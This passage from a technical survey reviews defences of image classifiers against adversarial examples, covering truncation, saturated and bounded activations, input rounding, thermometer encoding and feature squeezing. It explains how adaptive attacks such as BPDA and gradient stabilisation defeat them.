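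With k = 50, the trained defence took less than 25% longer to make a prediction than the unprotected network. Analysis by Synthesis, a rival defence that fits a generative model of each class to every input, was more than 1,000 times slower. In the 2022 version, truncation slowed training, raising the time per pass through the training data from 0.5 to about 30 seconds on MNIST and from about 14 to 33 seconds on CIFAR-10. Most of the slowdown on MNIST came from a custom layer that could not use the usual fast matrix operations. Full adversarial training took about five days per network.

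### Limited training data and newer attacks

The Gaussian theory assumes that the defender knows the distribution of the data. Delgosha and colleagues later removed this assumption for truncated linear classifiers with two classes. Suppose adversarial training finds the weights with the fewest errors on n training cases under the strongest possible attack. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error on new cases then exceeds that of the best truncated linear classifier by at most

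c√(d · ln(en[C(d, 2k) + C(d, 2)]/d)/n) + 5√(2 ln(8/δ)/n),

where c is a constant that the paper does not specify and C(d, 2k) is the number of ways to choose 2k of the d features. This count enters the bound because the 2k products that trimming removes can differ from case to case.

The excess error shrinks towards zero as n grows, whatever the distribution of the data. But the bound is too loose to be useful for the experiments. With 784 features, k = 10 and 60,000 training cases, the first square root is about 1.12 before it is multiplied by c, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. If c were 1, reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 8 million cases. Real training also uses approximate attacks and may not find the best weights.

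*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) gives newer figures for networks without truncation. It tested adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with several attacks on 10 pixels. One network classified 67.0% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.8% and 58.0% under two versions of sPGD, a gradient-based attack for ℓ0 budgets, and 41.6% under both Sparse-RS and sAA, which combines several attacks. A second network reached 50.3% under Sparse-RS and 50.2% under sAA.

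Random search was almost as effective as the combined attack on these networks, which supports its use by Beliaev and colleagues. Random search may be less effective against truncation, as the test with the wider pixel range suggested. Gradient-based attacks may be hindered by gradient masking, because a trimmed product provides no gradient. A proper test would search for values that the trimming does not remove.

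Results from the newer networks also suggest that better adversarial training could reduce the advantage of truncation. On a data set with 100 classes, the best network had an accuracy of 63.8% on clean images and 55.3% under sAA. In the 2022 experiments, the CIFAR-10 network without truncation had an accuracy of only 26.36% when the attack changed 8 pixels, even though CIFAR-10 has just ten classes. Part of that gap exists because the earlier attack could set pixels to enormous values.

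## Saturating the units inside a network

Trimming does little against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly. A bounded function inside a network can block such small changes, but only where the function is flat. Designers usually keep units out of these flat regions, but Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained networks to stay in them.

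They took the idea from nerve cells, whose branches switch abruptly between low and high voltages. They estimate that, because of this switching, at most 10 to a few hundred inputs can add up linearly. An attack that needs thousands of tiny changes to add up should therefore work poorly against such a cell.

### A penalty for leaving the flat region

Nayebi and Ganguli added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

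λ · Σ_l Σ_i φ_c(h_i^l),

where h_i^l is the input to unit i in layer l, and φ_c(z) is the distance from z to the nearest point where the unit's curve has zero slope. A ReLU is flat for all negative inputs, so its penalty is max(0, z), which pushes the unit towards switching off. A sigmoid is never perfectly flat, so they used its slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), as the penalty instead. The slope is 0.25 at z = 0, 0.105 at 2 and about 0.00005 at 10.

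The penalty covered every layer, including the softmax inputs. Training worked only if λ started at zero and rose gradually, reaching 1.74 for the sigmoid network. The table gives accuracy on MNIST digits, first on unaltered images and then under FGSM with a budget of 0.25 per pixel.

| Training | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6%, 0% | 98.1%, 0.41% | 99.35%, 5.62% |
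| Adversarial (FGSM) | 92.27%, 81.71% | 92.29%, 91.04% | 99.32%, 83.83% |
| Saturated | 97.01%, 94.43% | 95.24%, 94.59% | 99.33%, 98.45% |

The saturated networks were trained without adversarial examples, yet they did better under FGSM attack than networks trained on FGSM examples. Only the ReLU network lost much accuracy on clean inputs, about 3 percentage points.

Because FGSM takes a single step, Nayebi and Ganguli also ran longer attacks on the fully connected networks, each designed to make the network output a particular wrong digit. Gradient descent with the Adam optimiser usually fooled an ordinary network in fewer than 10 steps. In several cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, it failed on the saturated network even after 30 million steps. They also tried L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. It always fooled the ordinary network, usually within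 two steps. On the saturated network it failed in most cases after 1,000 steps, and succeeded only five times when started from the images the network classified most confidently.

To explain this, Nayebi and Ganguli moved in a straight line from an image of one digit to an image of another and measured how fast the predicted probabilities changed. For a small step dx, the change has length √(dxᵀJᵀGJ dx), where J contains the derivatives of the final scores with respect to the pixels and G, the Fisher information matrix, converts changes in the scores into changes in the probabilities. This length varied smoothly along the line in the ordinary network, but in the saturated one it stayed almost flat except for sharp peaks where the predicted class changed. At those peaks, the network was sensitive to only one direction in the input. They concluded that an attacker who follows gradients would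 struggle to cross the flat stretches and would find few directions to exploit.

The probabilities still have to change somewhere between the two digits, so a long flat stretch only makes the change more abrupt. An attacker can look in any direction for the nearest such change, which may be much closer than the one on the straight line to another digit.

They also proposed a mechanism that does not depend on flatness. The penalty produced many weights near zero and a few extreme ones. Changing every pixel by ε can shift a linear score by up to ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, and for a given Euclidean length this sum is smaller when a few weights dominate. In a simulation with 20,000 weights, the change needed to cause an error, relative to the typical size of the input, was almost 40% larger with heavy-tailed weights than with normally distributed ones. It was as much as 300%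 larger with weights drawn from the saturated network's distribution than with weights drawn from the ordinary network's.

### Gradients that round to zero

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, traced the apparent robustness to the limits of computer arithmetic. They trained their own three-layer networks with the saturation penalty and found the same high accuracy under FGSM. They then examined the gradients FGSM used.

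In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, compared with none in the ordinary network. The remaining entries were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than the ordinary network's, so they could have been rounding errors. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack left these images unchanged. On the few other images, it succeeded 62% of the time.

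Brendel and Bethge got around this by computing the gradient on a copy of the network with a lower gain, in which they multiplied the input of each sigmoid by a small constant. This moved the units back towards the steep part of the curve, where their slopes are large enough for the computer to represent. They used the copy only to choose the direction of the attack, then gave the altered image to the original network. In the ReLU network the softmax had saturated, so they scaled down the final scores instead.

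| Saturated network | Clean accuracy | FGSM, own gradients | FGSM, stabilised gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

A single sigmoid unit shows how this can happen. Suppose it computes σ(1000(x − 0.4)) from one pixel x, and an output above one half means class A. At x = 0.6, the input to the sigmoid is 200. The output differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is far below the smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. But lowering the pixel by 0.25, to 0.35, makes the input −50 and the output almost 0, so the class changes. With a gain of 10 instead of 1000, the input at x = 0.6 is only 2 and the gradient is about 1.05. Because this gradient is positive, the attacker knows to lower the pixel, which also works on the original unit.

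A gradient describes how the output responds to an infinitely small change, while an adversarial example may lie anywhere within the budget. The gradient can therefore be zero whether the function is constant over the whole permitted region or drops sharply a short distance away. If the zero comes from rounding, the exact gradient may even point towards the drop. A failed search does not show that no adversarial example exists. Showing that requires a statement about every permitted input, such as the inequality for truncated sums. Attackers use the same kind of substitute gradient against rounded inputs, whose true slope is zero almost everywhere.

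Brendel and Bethge did not have the original source code, so they could not rule out that Nayebi and Ganguli's networks differed from their own. They also did not test a convolutional network or repeat the longer attacks. Nayebi and Ganguli reported that the image kept changing during the 30 million steps, which suggests that not every gradient in that run was exactly zero, although rounding errors can also move an image. Brendel and Bethge's results therefore do not directly refute the 98.45% for the convolutional network. But their reproduced networks had similarly saturated units and heavy-tailed weights, the two proposed mechanisms of protection, and one well-aimed step still fooled almost all of them.

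Fontana (2021), in *AND/OR Trade-off in Artificial Neurons*, attributes the failure to the size of the weights. If a unit's positive weights add up to 100, changing each of the corresponding inputs by 0.25 shifts the unit's total input by 25, which can move a sigmoid's input from 12 to −13, from one flat end of the curve to the other. If the weights add up to 1, the same change shifts the total by only 0.25. Fontana therefore fixed the sum of each unit's positive weights at 1, limited the sum of the negative ones to the same size, and rewarded saturation along with other properties.

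On MNIST, Fontana's network had a clean accuracy of 96.4%, compared with 97.4% for an ordinary one. At a budget of 0.25, it classified 76.9% of images correctly under FGSM and 66.1% under PGD, while the ordinary network classified only 0.2% correctly under FGSM. PGD was more effective than FGSM, as expected if the gradients are informative. But Fontana reports no gradient-free attacks, so some gradient masking may remain.

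### Bounded ReLUs

Zantedeschi and colleagues capped the output of each unit instead of penalising its input. Their stability bound, t‖1‖, limits the Euclidean distance the network's output can move, where t is the cut-off. In their experiments t was 1 and the network had ten output probabilities, so the bound was √10, or about 3.16. Any two sets of probabilities are at most √2, or about 1.41, apart, so the bound does not rule out any possible change in the output.

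The experimental evidence for the cap was also mixed. Zantedeschi and colleagues tested it on MNIST against FGSM with a budget of 0.1. The cap raised the accuracy of a plain convolutional network from 73.9% to 87.7%, but lowered that of a network with a shortcut between layers from 61.9% to 58.5%.

Their full defence combines the cap with Gaussian noise added to the training images, and most of the benefit seems to come from the noise. They measured how steeply the loss changes around test images and found a value of 0.061 for an undefended network, 0.024 with noise alone and 0.075 with both noise and the cap. Adding the cap thus cancelled the smoothing from the noise. It did slightly increase the average change that an FGSM search needed to cause an error, from 44% to 47% of the image's length. Against CIFAR-10 images altered to fool a different network, the defended network without the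 cap did better than the one with it under all five attacks.

The defence's inventors ran white-box tests on the network itself using FGSM, sometimes after a random first step. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) then applied an existing attack unmodified and succeeded on every image. They acknowledge that the inventors claimed only that the defence makes attacks visible, not that it stops them, but reply that their adversarial examples need only slightly more distortion than usual.

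### Tent activations

A bounded ReLU still gives its largest response to inputs far outside the training data. Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, argue that attackers exploit such responses, and that sigmoid and tanh units have the same weakness although their outputs are bounded. Their tent activation is

f(x) = max(0, δ − |x|).

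The output of a tent function peaks at δ when x is 0, falls linearly to zero at ±δ and stays at zero beyond. The network learns the width δ during training, and a penalty keeps it small. Like wrapping, a tent removes the influence of extreme values. But it doesn't reduce small changes within ±δ, because the slope there is 1 or −1.

Rozsa and Boult tested the tents with six attacks from a standard software toolbox. BIM applies FGSM repeatedly. DeepFool and the two Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attacks search for small changes that cause an error. The table shows accuracy on MNIST for the best tent network and for a ReLU network adversarially trained with PGD. For the transferred attacks, Rozsa and Boult made the adversarial examples on an ordinary ReLU network and then tested the tent network on them.

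| Attack | Tents, direct attack | Tents, transferred attack | Adversarial training, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.56% | 73.90% | 96.13% |
| BIM | 88.38% | 83.82% | 91.46% |
| PGD | 88.37% | 83.88% | 91.46% |
| DeepFool | 92.92% | 98.82% | 2.09% |
| C&W, ℓ2 | 95.81% | 98.11% | 85.17% |
| C&W, ℓ∞ | 97.77% | 98.25% | 94.58% |

The paper's main claim is that tents average 91.8% over the six direct attacks, compared with 76.8% for adversarial training. The whole difference comes from DeepFool, without which the averages are 91.6% for tents and 91.8% for adversarial training.

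DeepFool and the ℓ2 attack could change an image by any amount. An attacker with no limit can turn any digit into another, so a competent search should almost always succeed. The tent network's 92.92% under DeepFool therefore reflects a failed search rather than a robust network. Rozsa and Boult point out that some of the successful ℓ2 changes on colour images were plainly visible, but their tables do not report how large the changes were.

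For FGSM, BIM and PGD, all limited to 0.3 per pixel, the transferred attacks worked better than the direct ones. This is a common sign of gradient masking, because an attacker with full access to the tent network could have used the same transferred images. The single step of FGSM also fooled the tent network slightly more often than the repeated steps of PGD.

On CIFAR-10, PGD lowered the accuracy of a large tent network from 85.3% to 84.6%, and that of an adversarially trained network from 86.7% to 51.6%. Transferred PGD examples were again slightly more effective than direct ones, lowering the tent network's accuracy to 83.9%. Rozsa and Boult did not design an attack specifically for tents. Brendel and Bethge's approach would suggest computing gradients on a copy of the network with wider tents.

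### Bounding the scores before the softmax

A bound can also go at the end of the network, on the class scores that enter the softmax. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) show in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* why limiting these scores with tanh does not help, although it looks like a simple alternative to defences that penalise large scores.

The usual training loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. It keeps falling as the correct class's score rises further above the others, so no finite scores minimise it. If each score is γ · tanh(z), with γ fixed, it stays between −γ and γ. But tanh never reaches 1, so increasing z for the correct class still lowers the loss a little. Kanai and colleagues prove that the optimal scores are then finite but the optimal values of z are infinite, assuming the network is flexible enough to produce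 any score for any training image. Real training stops earlier, but reducing the loss still favours values of z with larger magnitudes.

The test used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 100 steps of PGD, with a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. Robust accuracy was almost zero for networks whose score vectors were longer than about seven. Networks with tanh had short score vectors but were still vulnerable when the vectors entering tanh were long.

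Their alternative, the bounded logit function, can be written as

g(z) = tanh(z/2) + 2zσ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

The function rises to about 1.2 at z = 2.4 and then falls back towards 1. Pushing z past the peak gains nothing in training, so the inputs to the function stay small too. The scale γ has to stay fixed, because when Kanai and colleagues let the network learn it, γ grew and the benefit disappeared.

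The function's slope changes sign beyond the peak, which could mislead an attack that follows gradients. Kanai and colleagues therefore computed PGD's gradients with tanh in place of their function and tested the resulting images on the original network. The substitution made the attack stronger only at budgets above 10, and only for networks without adversarial training. They also used SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, and Square Attack, which searches at random. The table gives robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8.

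| Training | SPSA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, bounded logit function | 23.4% | 31.7% |
| Adversarial | 56.6% | 54.5% |
| Adversarial, bounded logit function | 58.7% | 53.8% |

Gradient masking cannot affect Square Attack, so the rise from 0.3% to 31.7% suggests that the function removes some real weaknesses. But 5,000 random queries per image may miss many adversarial examples, and SPSA ran for only 10 iterations because it requires so much computation. With adversarial training, the function made little difference. Each figure comes from a single training run.

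How sharply an activation function bends may matter as well as whether it is bounded. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), adversarially trained networks are most robust when the largest second derivative of their activation function is between 4 and 10. The largest second derivative of tanh is about 0.77. The paper reports this range for a family of adjustable functions, so a steeper tanh may not work equally well.

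### Dynamic Tanh and massive activations

Bounded functions have also returned to the inside of large networks for reasons unrelated to security. In *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), Zhu, Chen and colleagues proposed replacing layer normalisation with Dynamic Tanh, which computes

γ · tanh(αx) + β

for each activation x, where training learns α, γ and β. They had noticed that the layer normalisation in trained transformers often maps its inputs to outputs along a similar S-shaped curve. They introduced the function to make networks train well without normalisation, not to resist attacks. Because the network learns both α and γ, it can offset the squeezing of small changes, just as a network trained on squeezed inputs can enlarge its weights.

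Layer normalisation and Dynamic Tanh differ in how a single huge activation affects the other entries. Suppose a vector has 768 entries, one equal to 6,000 and the rest near 1 or −1. Layer normalisation divides everything by about 216, which almost erases the differences between the ordinary entries. Dynamic Tanh with α = 0.5 and γ = 1 turns the huge entry into 1 and the ordinary ones into about 0.46 or −0.46.

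Activations of this size do occur, and researchers call them massive activations when a handful are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found values of about 2,000 in a small vision transformer, 6,000 in a small language model and 15,000 in a ResNet-18. They argue that these values make networks more robust, which would be a reason not to clip them.

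Fahradyan and colleagues start from the boundary where a ReLU unit switches on or off. For a unit with weights w and bias b, this boundary lies at a distance of |w·x + b|/‖w‖ from the unit's input x. If one entry of x is huge and every unit gives it enough weight, all these distances are large, so a small change to x cannot switch any unit. They prove this for fully connected ReLU networks with shortcuts between layers, which carry the huge value forward. The proof doesn't cover attention or normalisation layers.

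They then tracked several networks during training, including a fully connected network on MNIST, a ResNet-18 and vision transformers on photographs, and small language models. They recorded the three largest activations, the accuracy under attack, and the local complexity, which is the number of switching boundaries that cross a small neighbourhood of each input. As the large activations grew, local complexity fell and accuracy under attack rose. The attack was AutoAttack, which combines gradient-based attacks and, for images, Square Attack. On language models, it altered the numerical vectors that represent the words.

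This pattern could have a common cause, so the researchers also set the largest activations to zero in trained networks. In the table, consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, correct or not.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| Vision transformer | 4 largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
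| Vision transformer | 4 at random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT, small | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| GPT, small | 4 largest | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| GPT, small | 4 at random | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483.28 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,255.83 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 at random | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,517.70 |

Removing the largest activations clearly makes predictions easier to change. But it also damages the networks, cutting the GPT's accuracy by more than half, and this damage may itself make them unstable. Removing a few random activations is a weak control because these are small and losing them hardly affects the network.

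The attack budgets were also very small. On photographs, AutoAttack could change each pixel by at most 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness step of an 8-bit image and about a twelfth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. On MNIST the budget was 0.03, a tenth of the usual one. The gradient-based attacks ran for only 10 steps, with five restarts.

A network's slope can also be steep at inputs far from any switching boundary. A purely linear model has no switching boundaries, so its local complexity is zero, yet small changes to 1,000 features moved the linear score in the earlier example by 5. Massive activations could likewise make a network locally linear without making it less sensitive.

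Fahradyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing massive activations with their averages, instead of zero, barely affected a model's performance. Attacking networks altered in that way, or with their large values clipped, would separate the loss of robustness from the general damage to performance.

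## Rounding pixels to a few levels

A saturated sigmoid has a tiny slope that a computer may round to zero. A function that rounds its input has a slope of exactly zero, except at the jumps between levels, where the slope is undefined. Several defences round an image's pixels before the network receives them, to try to remove small changes. Many of the early tests that seemed to confirm that this worked used attacks that need a nonzero gradient, which rounding does not provide.

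### One pixel and sixteen shades

Digital images usually store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). Bit-depth reduction rounds these 256 levels to a smaller number. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, spaced 17 apart (0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255). Every value from 94 to 110 becomes 102, so if an attacker raises a pixel from 100 to 108, the network still receives 102.

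Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argue in *Feature Squeezing* that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that the extra detail gives attackers more ways to alter an image. People can hardly tell a photograph with 4 bits per colour from the original. Xu and colleagues therefore expected a classifier to work well on rounded images too, while many of the attacker's possible alterations would round to the same image.

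Rounding can also enlarge a change. A pixel of 110 becomes 102, but a pixel of 111 becomes 119, so a difference of 1 becomes a difference of 17. Xu and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every pixel is either 0.49 or 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The image looks uniformly grey to a person, but rounding it to black and white reveals whatever picture the attacker chose.

For a linear score with evenly spread pixel values, the two effects cancel out on average, as in the earlier example with 1,000 features. An attacker who knows the levels can get the same effect by changing fewer pixels. To match a push of 8 steps on every pixel, the attacker only needs to raise the 8 in 17 pixels that would cross into the next level.

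### One digit for each threshold

After bit-depth reduction, a pixel still enters the network as one number with one weight, so the first layer's response to brightness is linear apart from the small steps. Thermometer encoding, which Buckman and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces the number with a list of zeros and ones. With l levels, the k-th digit is 1 if the brightness x is greater than k/l, and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising it to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, but raising it to 0.71 gives 1111111000.

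Each digit has its own weight, so a unit in the first layer can respond strongly to the difference between 0.65 and 0.75 but not to any other difference in brightness. According to Athalye and colleagues, the encoding was meant to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Goodfellow also helped invent the encoding.

The encoding has the same problem at its thresholds as bit-depth reduction. When the brightness passes 0.7, the whole weight of the seventh digit enters the sum at once. With ten levels and evenly spread pixel values, raising every pixel by 0.031, a common limit on perturbations for CIFAR-10, switches on another digit for about 31% of the pixels.

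### Rounding against attacks that ignore it

Xu and colleagues tested bit-depth reduction against up to eleven attacks per data set, all designed without knowledge of the rounding. They compared it with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a 2×2 block. The attacks started from 100 images that the network had classified correctly, so accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy, which is measured on ordinary test images.

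| Data | Transform | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.84% | 2.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits | 94.55% | 20.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 bits | 93.11% | 44.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | Median filter | 89.29% | 77.27% |
| ImageNet | None | 69.70% | 2.78% |
| ImageNet | 5 bits | 69.40% | 30.56% |
| ImageNet | 4 bits | 68.00% | 52.11% |
| ImageNet | Median filter | 65.40% | 68.11% |

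These averages combine very different results for different attacks. On CIFAR-10, rounding to 4 bits raised accuracy from 0% to 84% under the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, but only from 15% to 21% under FGSM. This is probably because the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, which rounding easily disrupts. FGSM shifts every pixel by the full allowed amount, and rounding preserves that shift on average. Rounding also did little against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount, because changes that large survive rounding.

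### Comparing predictions before and after

Xu and colleagues use rounding to detect attacks, as part of a method called feature squeezing, and do not recommend it as a defence by itself. The detector runs the network on the original image and on several simplified copies. For each copy, it adds up the absolute differences between the copy's class probabilities and the original's, which gives a distance between 0 and 2. It flags the image if the largest distance exceeds a threshold.

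Suppose the network gives an image a 95% probability of being a ship and 5% of being a frog, but gives the rounded copy 10% and 90%. The distance between the two predictions is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.70. This exceeds the threshold of 1.14 used on CIFAR-10, so the detector would flag the image. Xu and colleagues set each threshold without needing adversarial examples, by choosing a value that at most 5% of a set of ordinary images exceeded.

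The full detector combines rounding with a median filter and, for colour images, a third method that averages similar patches from different parts of the image. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that the full detector, the best single rounding and the 2×2 median filter each detected.

| Data | Full detector | Rounding alone | Median filter alone | False alarms, full detector |
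|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 90.3% | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 44.6% | 83.6% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 75.1% | 81.6% | 8.3% |

Most of the success on colour images comes from the median filter. Adding the other two methods improved detection on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point. The detector did worst against the simplest attacks, finding only 21% of the examples from FGSM and 55% of those from BIM, which applies FGSM repeatedly. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks make larger changes, which squeezing cannot undo. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the detector caught every example from a Carlini–Wagner attack whose changes had an average Euclidean length of 0.36, almost the same as BIM's 0.37.

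He, Wei and colleagues soon designed an adaptive attack on an earlier version of the detector. Their attack penalises any difference between the predictions for the original and the squeezed image, so it searches for an image that the network misclassifies in the same way before and after squeezing. Since rounding provides no gradient, the attack restarts from several random points and relies on one of the results still working after rounding. It succeeded on every MNIST image they tried, and they reported similar results on CIFAR-10.

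Xu and colleagues reran this attack on MNIST with their own network and a much stricter threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. It succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class counted, and on 24% when the attacker wanted the least likely class. Many of the altered digits looked obviously wrong, so Xu and colleagues clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, and the success rate fell to 1% or less. But they seem to have applied this limit only after the attack had found its changes, and an attack that searched within the limit from the start would be a stronger test.

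They also tried to make the detector unpredictable by choosing the cut-off between black and white at random. This reduced the 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three possible cut-offs at once raised it to 46.5%, but had to make even larger changes.

### Supplying the missing gradient

Random restarts are a slow way to attack a network that rounds its inputs. Athalye and colleagues developed a more direct method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Each step of a gradient attack has a forward pass, which computes the network's prediction, and a backward pass, which computes how the loss depends on each pixel. BPDA keeps the real rounding in the forward pass, so the attacker sees the defended network's real predictions. In the backward pass, it replaces the rounding with a smooth function that approximates it.

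For bit-depth reduction, the replacement is simply g(x) = x, which has a slope of 1. A rounded value is never more than half a level from the original, so over longer distances the staircase climbs as fast as a straight line. The attacker therefore computes the gradient of the undefended network f at the rounded image and applies it to the original one:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

A pixel of 105 rounds to 102. The true gradient is zero, because 104 and 106 also round to 102. If a brighter pixel would raise the loss, the BPDA gradient is positive, so the attack increases the pixel's value. In steps of 2, the first two moves have no effect on the rounded value, but the third takes the pixel to 111, which rounds to 119. A pixel of 100 would not reach the next level within a budget of 8, but the attack only needs enough of the other pixels to do so.

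Thermometer encoding needs a different replacement, because its output is a list of digits. Athalye and colleagues replace each digit with a ramp that stays at 0 until the brightness reaches the digit's threshold and then rises with the brightness. At a brightness of 0.66, six of the ten ramps have a slope of 1 and the other four have a slope of 0, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the gradients for the six digits that are on.

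These gradients are approximate, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Using the ramps in the forward pass as well would give exact gradients, but of a different network from the one being attacked. Athalye and colleagues found that this was many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding.

### The 2018 evaluation

The original thermometer encoding paper tested the defence with its own attack, designed for discrete inputs. With a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, the network kept 50% robust accuracy without adversarial training and 80% with it. BPDA reduced the accuracy of the network without adversarial training to 1% at about half that budget and to 0% at the full budget, so the encoding alone gave no measurable protection.

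The accuracy of the network with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%. This is worse than adversarial training without the encoding, for which Athalye and colleagues give 47% in one place and 50% in another. They explain that the network had trained only on examples from the weaker attack and could not withstand a stronger one.

The inventors' results had already shown the same sign of gradient masking as the tent networks. Adversarial examples made on a different network, without access to the defended one, reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack reduced it only to 80%.

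Guo and colleagues proposed bit-depth reduction for ImageNet photographs as one of five transforms, along with cropping, JPEG compression and two methods that rebuild parts of the image. The strongest transform kept accuracy above 60%. Athalye and colleagues bypassed all five, using the identity replacement for rounding and JPEG compression. They reduced accuracy to 0% against the strongest transform, and every time made the network predict the wrong class they had chosen.

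These were typical cases. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradients being hard to use. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

### The same result in 2026

Developers still put rounding in front of newer systems. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied a small network on a device that answers when its confidence is high and otherwise sends the image to a larger network in the cloud. The attacker tries to lower that confidence so that needless requests overload the shared cloud service. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, changes of at most 8 brightness steps raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%.

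Gu and colleagues tried twelve kinds of preprocessing, including rounding to 7, 6 and 5 bits and rounding combined with a median filter. When the attacker did not know about the preprocessing, strong JPEG compression worked best but lowered the share only to 85.6%. Rounding with a median filter left it above 90%. When the attacker allowed for the preprocessing, using BPDA with the identity replacement for rounding, the share returned to at least 99.8% in every setting.

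Preprocessing also affected ordinary images. At worst, it lowered the small network's accuracy on them by 6.1 percentage points, from 73.1%. It also raised the share of them sent to the cloud by as much as 7.5 percentage points, which added to the load the defence was meant to prevent.

The test was a hard one for rounding. At 5 bits the levels are about 8.2 brightness steps apart, so an attacker with a budget of 8 steps can push almost any pixel to the next level in either direction. Without preprocessing, an attacker needed a budget of only half a step to get almost every image sent to the cloud. Gu and colleagues tested preprocessing only at 8 steps, so rounding might still force an attacker to make larger changes than they would need without it. But it gave no protection at 8 steps, a budget that researchers commonly use.

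Gu and colleagues present their results as a challenge to DefQ, a recent defence that rounds the inputs of networks that can stop early. DefQ's inventors had conjectured that defences of this kind would survive adaptive attacks. Gu and colleagues used the same family of transforms but did not test DefQ itself.

Other preprocessing has similar weaknesses in simulated robots. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked the camera images of agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. JPEG compression and median filtering recovered part of the lost performance when the attacker ignored them, and less when the attacker accounted for them. They helped most in sliding a plate and least in balancing a pole on a cart. Zhang and colleagues suggest that smoothing blurs the thin pole, whose angle the agent has to see.

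### Attackers who do not know

Defenders can reply that many attackers will not know about the preprocessing. For example, someone may prepare adversarial examples on a public network and send them to a service that rounds its inputs without disclosing it. Rounding needs no retraining, and on CIFAR-10 the 4-bit version stopped nearly half of the attacks that Xu and colleagues tried while lowering clean accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points.

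Rounding helps against such attackers, but unevenly, as the results for FGSM and for the cloud service show. The benefit ends once the attacker guesses the method. Only a few bit depths are common, and an attacker can prepare for several at once, as in the attack on three cut-offs.

Feature squeezing can also help detect an attacker who has to experiment on the live service. It flagged 22% of the failed attempts on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.9% of ordinary images. If the flags were independent, at least one of ten failed attempts would be flagged 92% of the time. But the same would be true of ten ordinary images 40% of the time, so an operator would have to look for users who are flagged repeatedly. An attacker with a copy of the network can experiment on that copy without being flagged.

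### A defence that claims to survive

Guesmi and Shafique (*DRIFT*, 2025) accept that fixed transforms fail. In their ImageNet tests, a vision transformer behind strong JPEG compression classified 74.1% of clean images correctly. With a budget of 4 brightness steps, a PGD attack that ignored the compression reduced accuracy to 35.5%, and one that accounted for it reduced accuracy to 0%.

DRIFT is an alternative to rounding that places a random choice of small trained filters in front of an existing network. An adaptive attacker can get around ordinary random transforms by averaging the gradients over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). This works because the gradients mostly point in similar directions. DRIFT trains its four filters so that their gradients point in different directions, while the predictions stay the same.

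The filters are smooth, so the attacker can compute exact gradients. With EOT and 40 steps of PGD, the defended transformer kept 56.7% accuracy, and a ResNet kept 53.8%. Guesmi and Shafique also report higher figures, 64.2% and 60.2%, for attacks that add BPDA. BPDA replaces the exact gradient with an approximate one, which makes the attack weaker, so the lower figures are more relevant.

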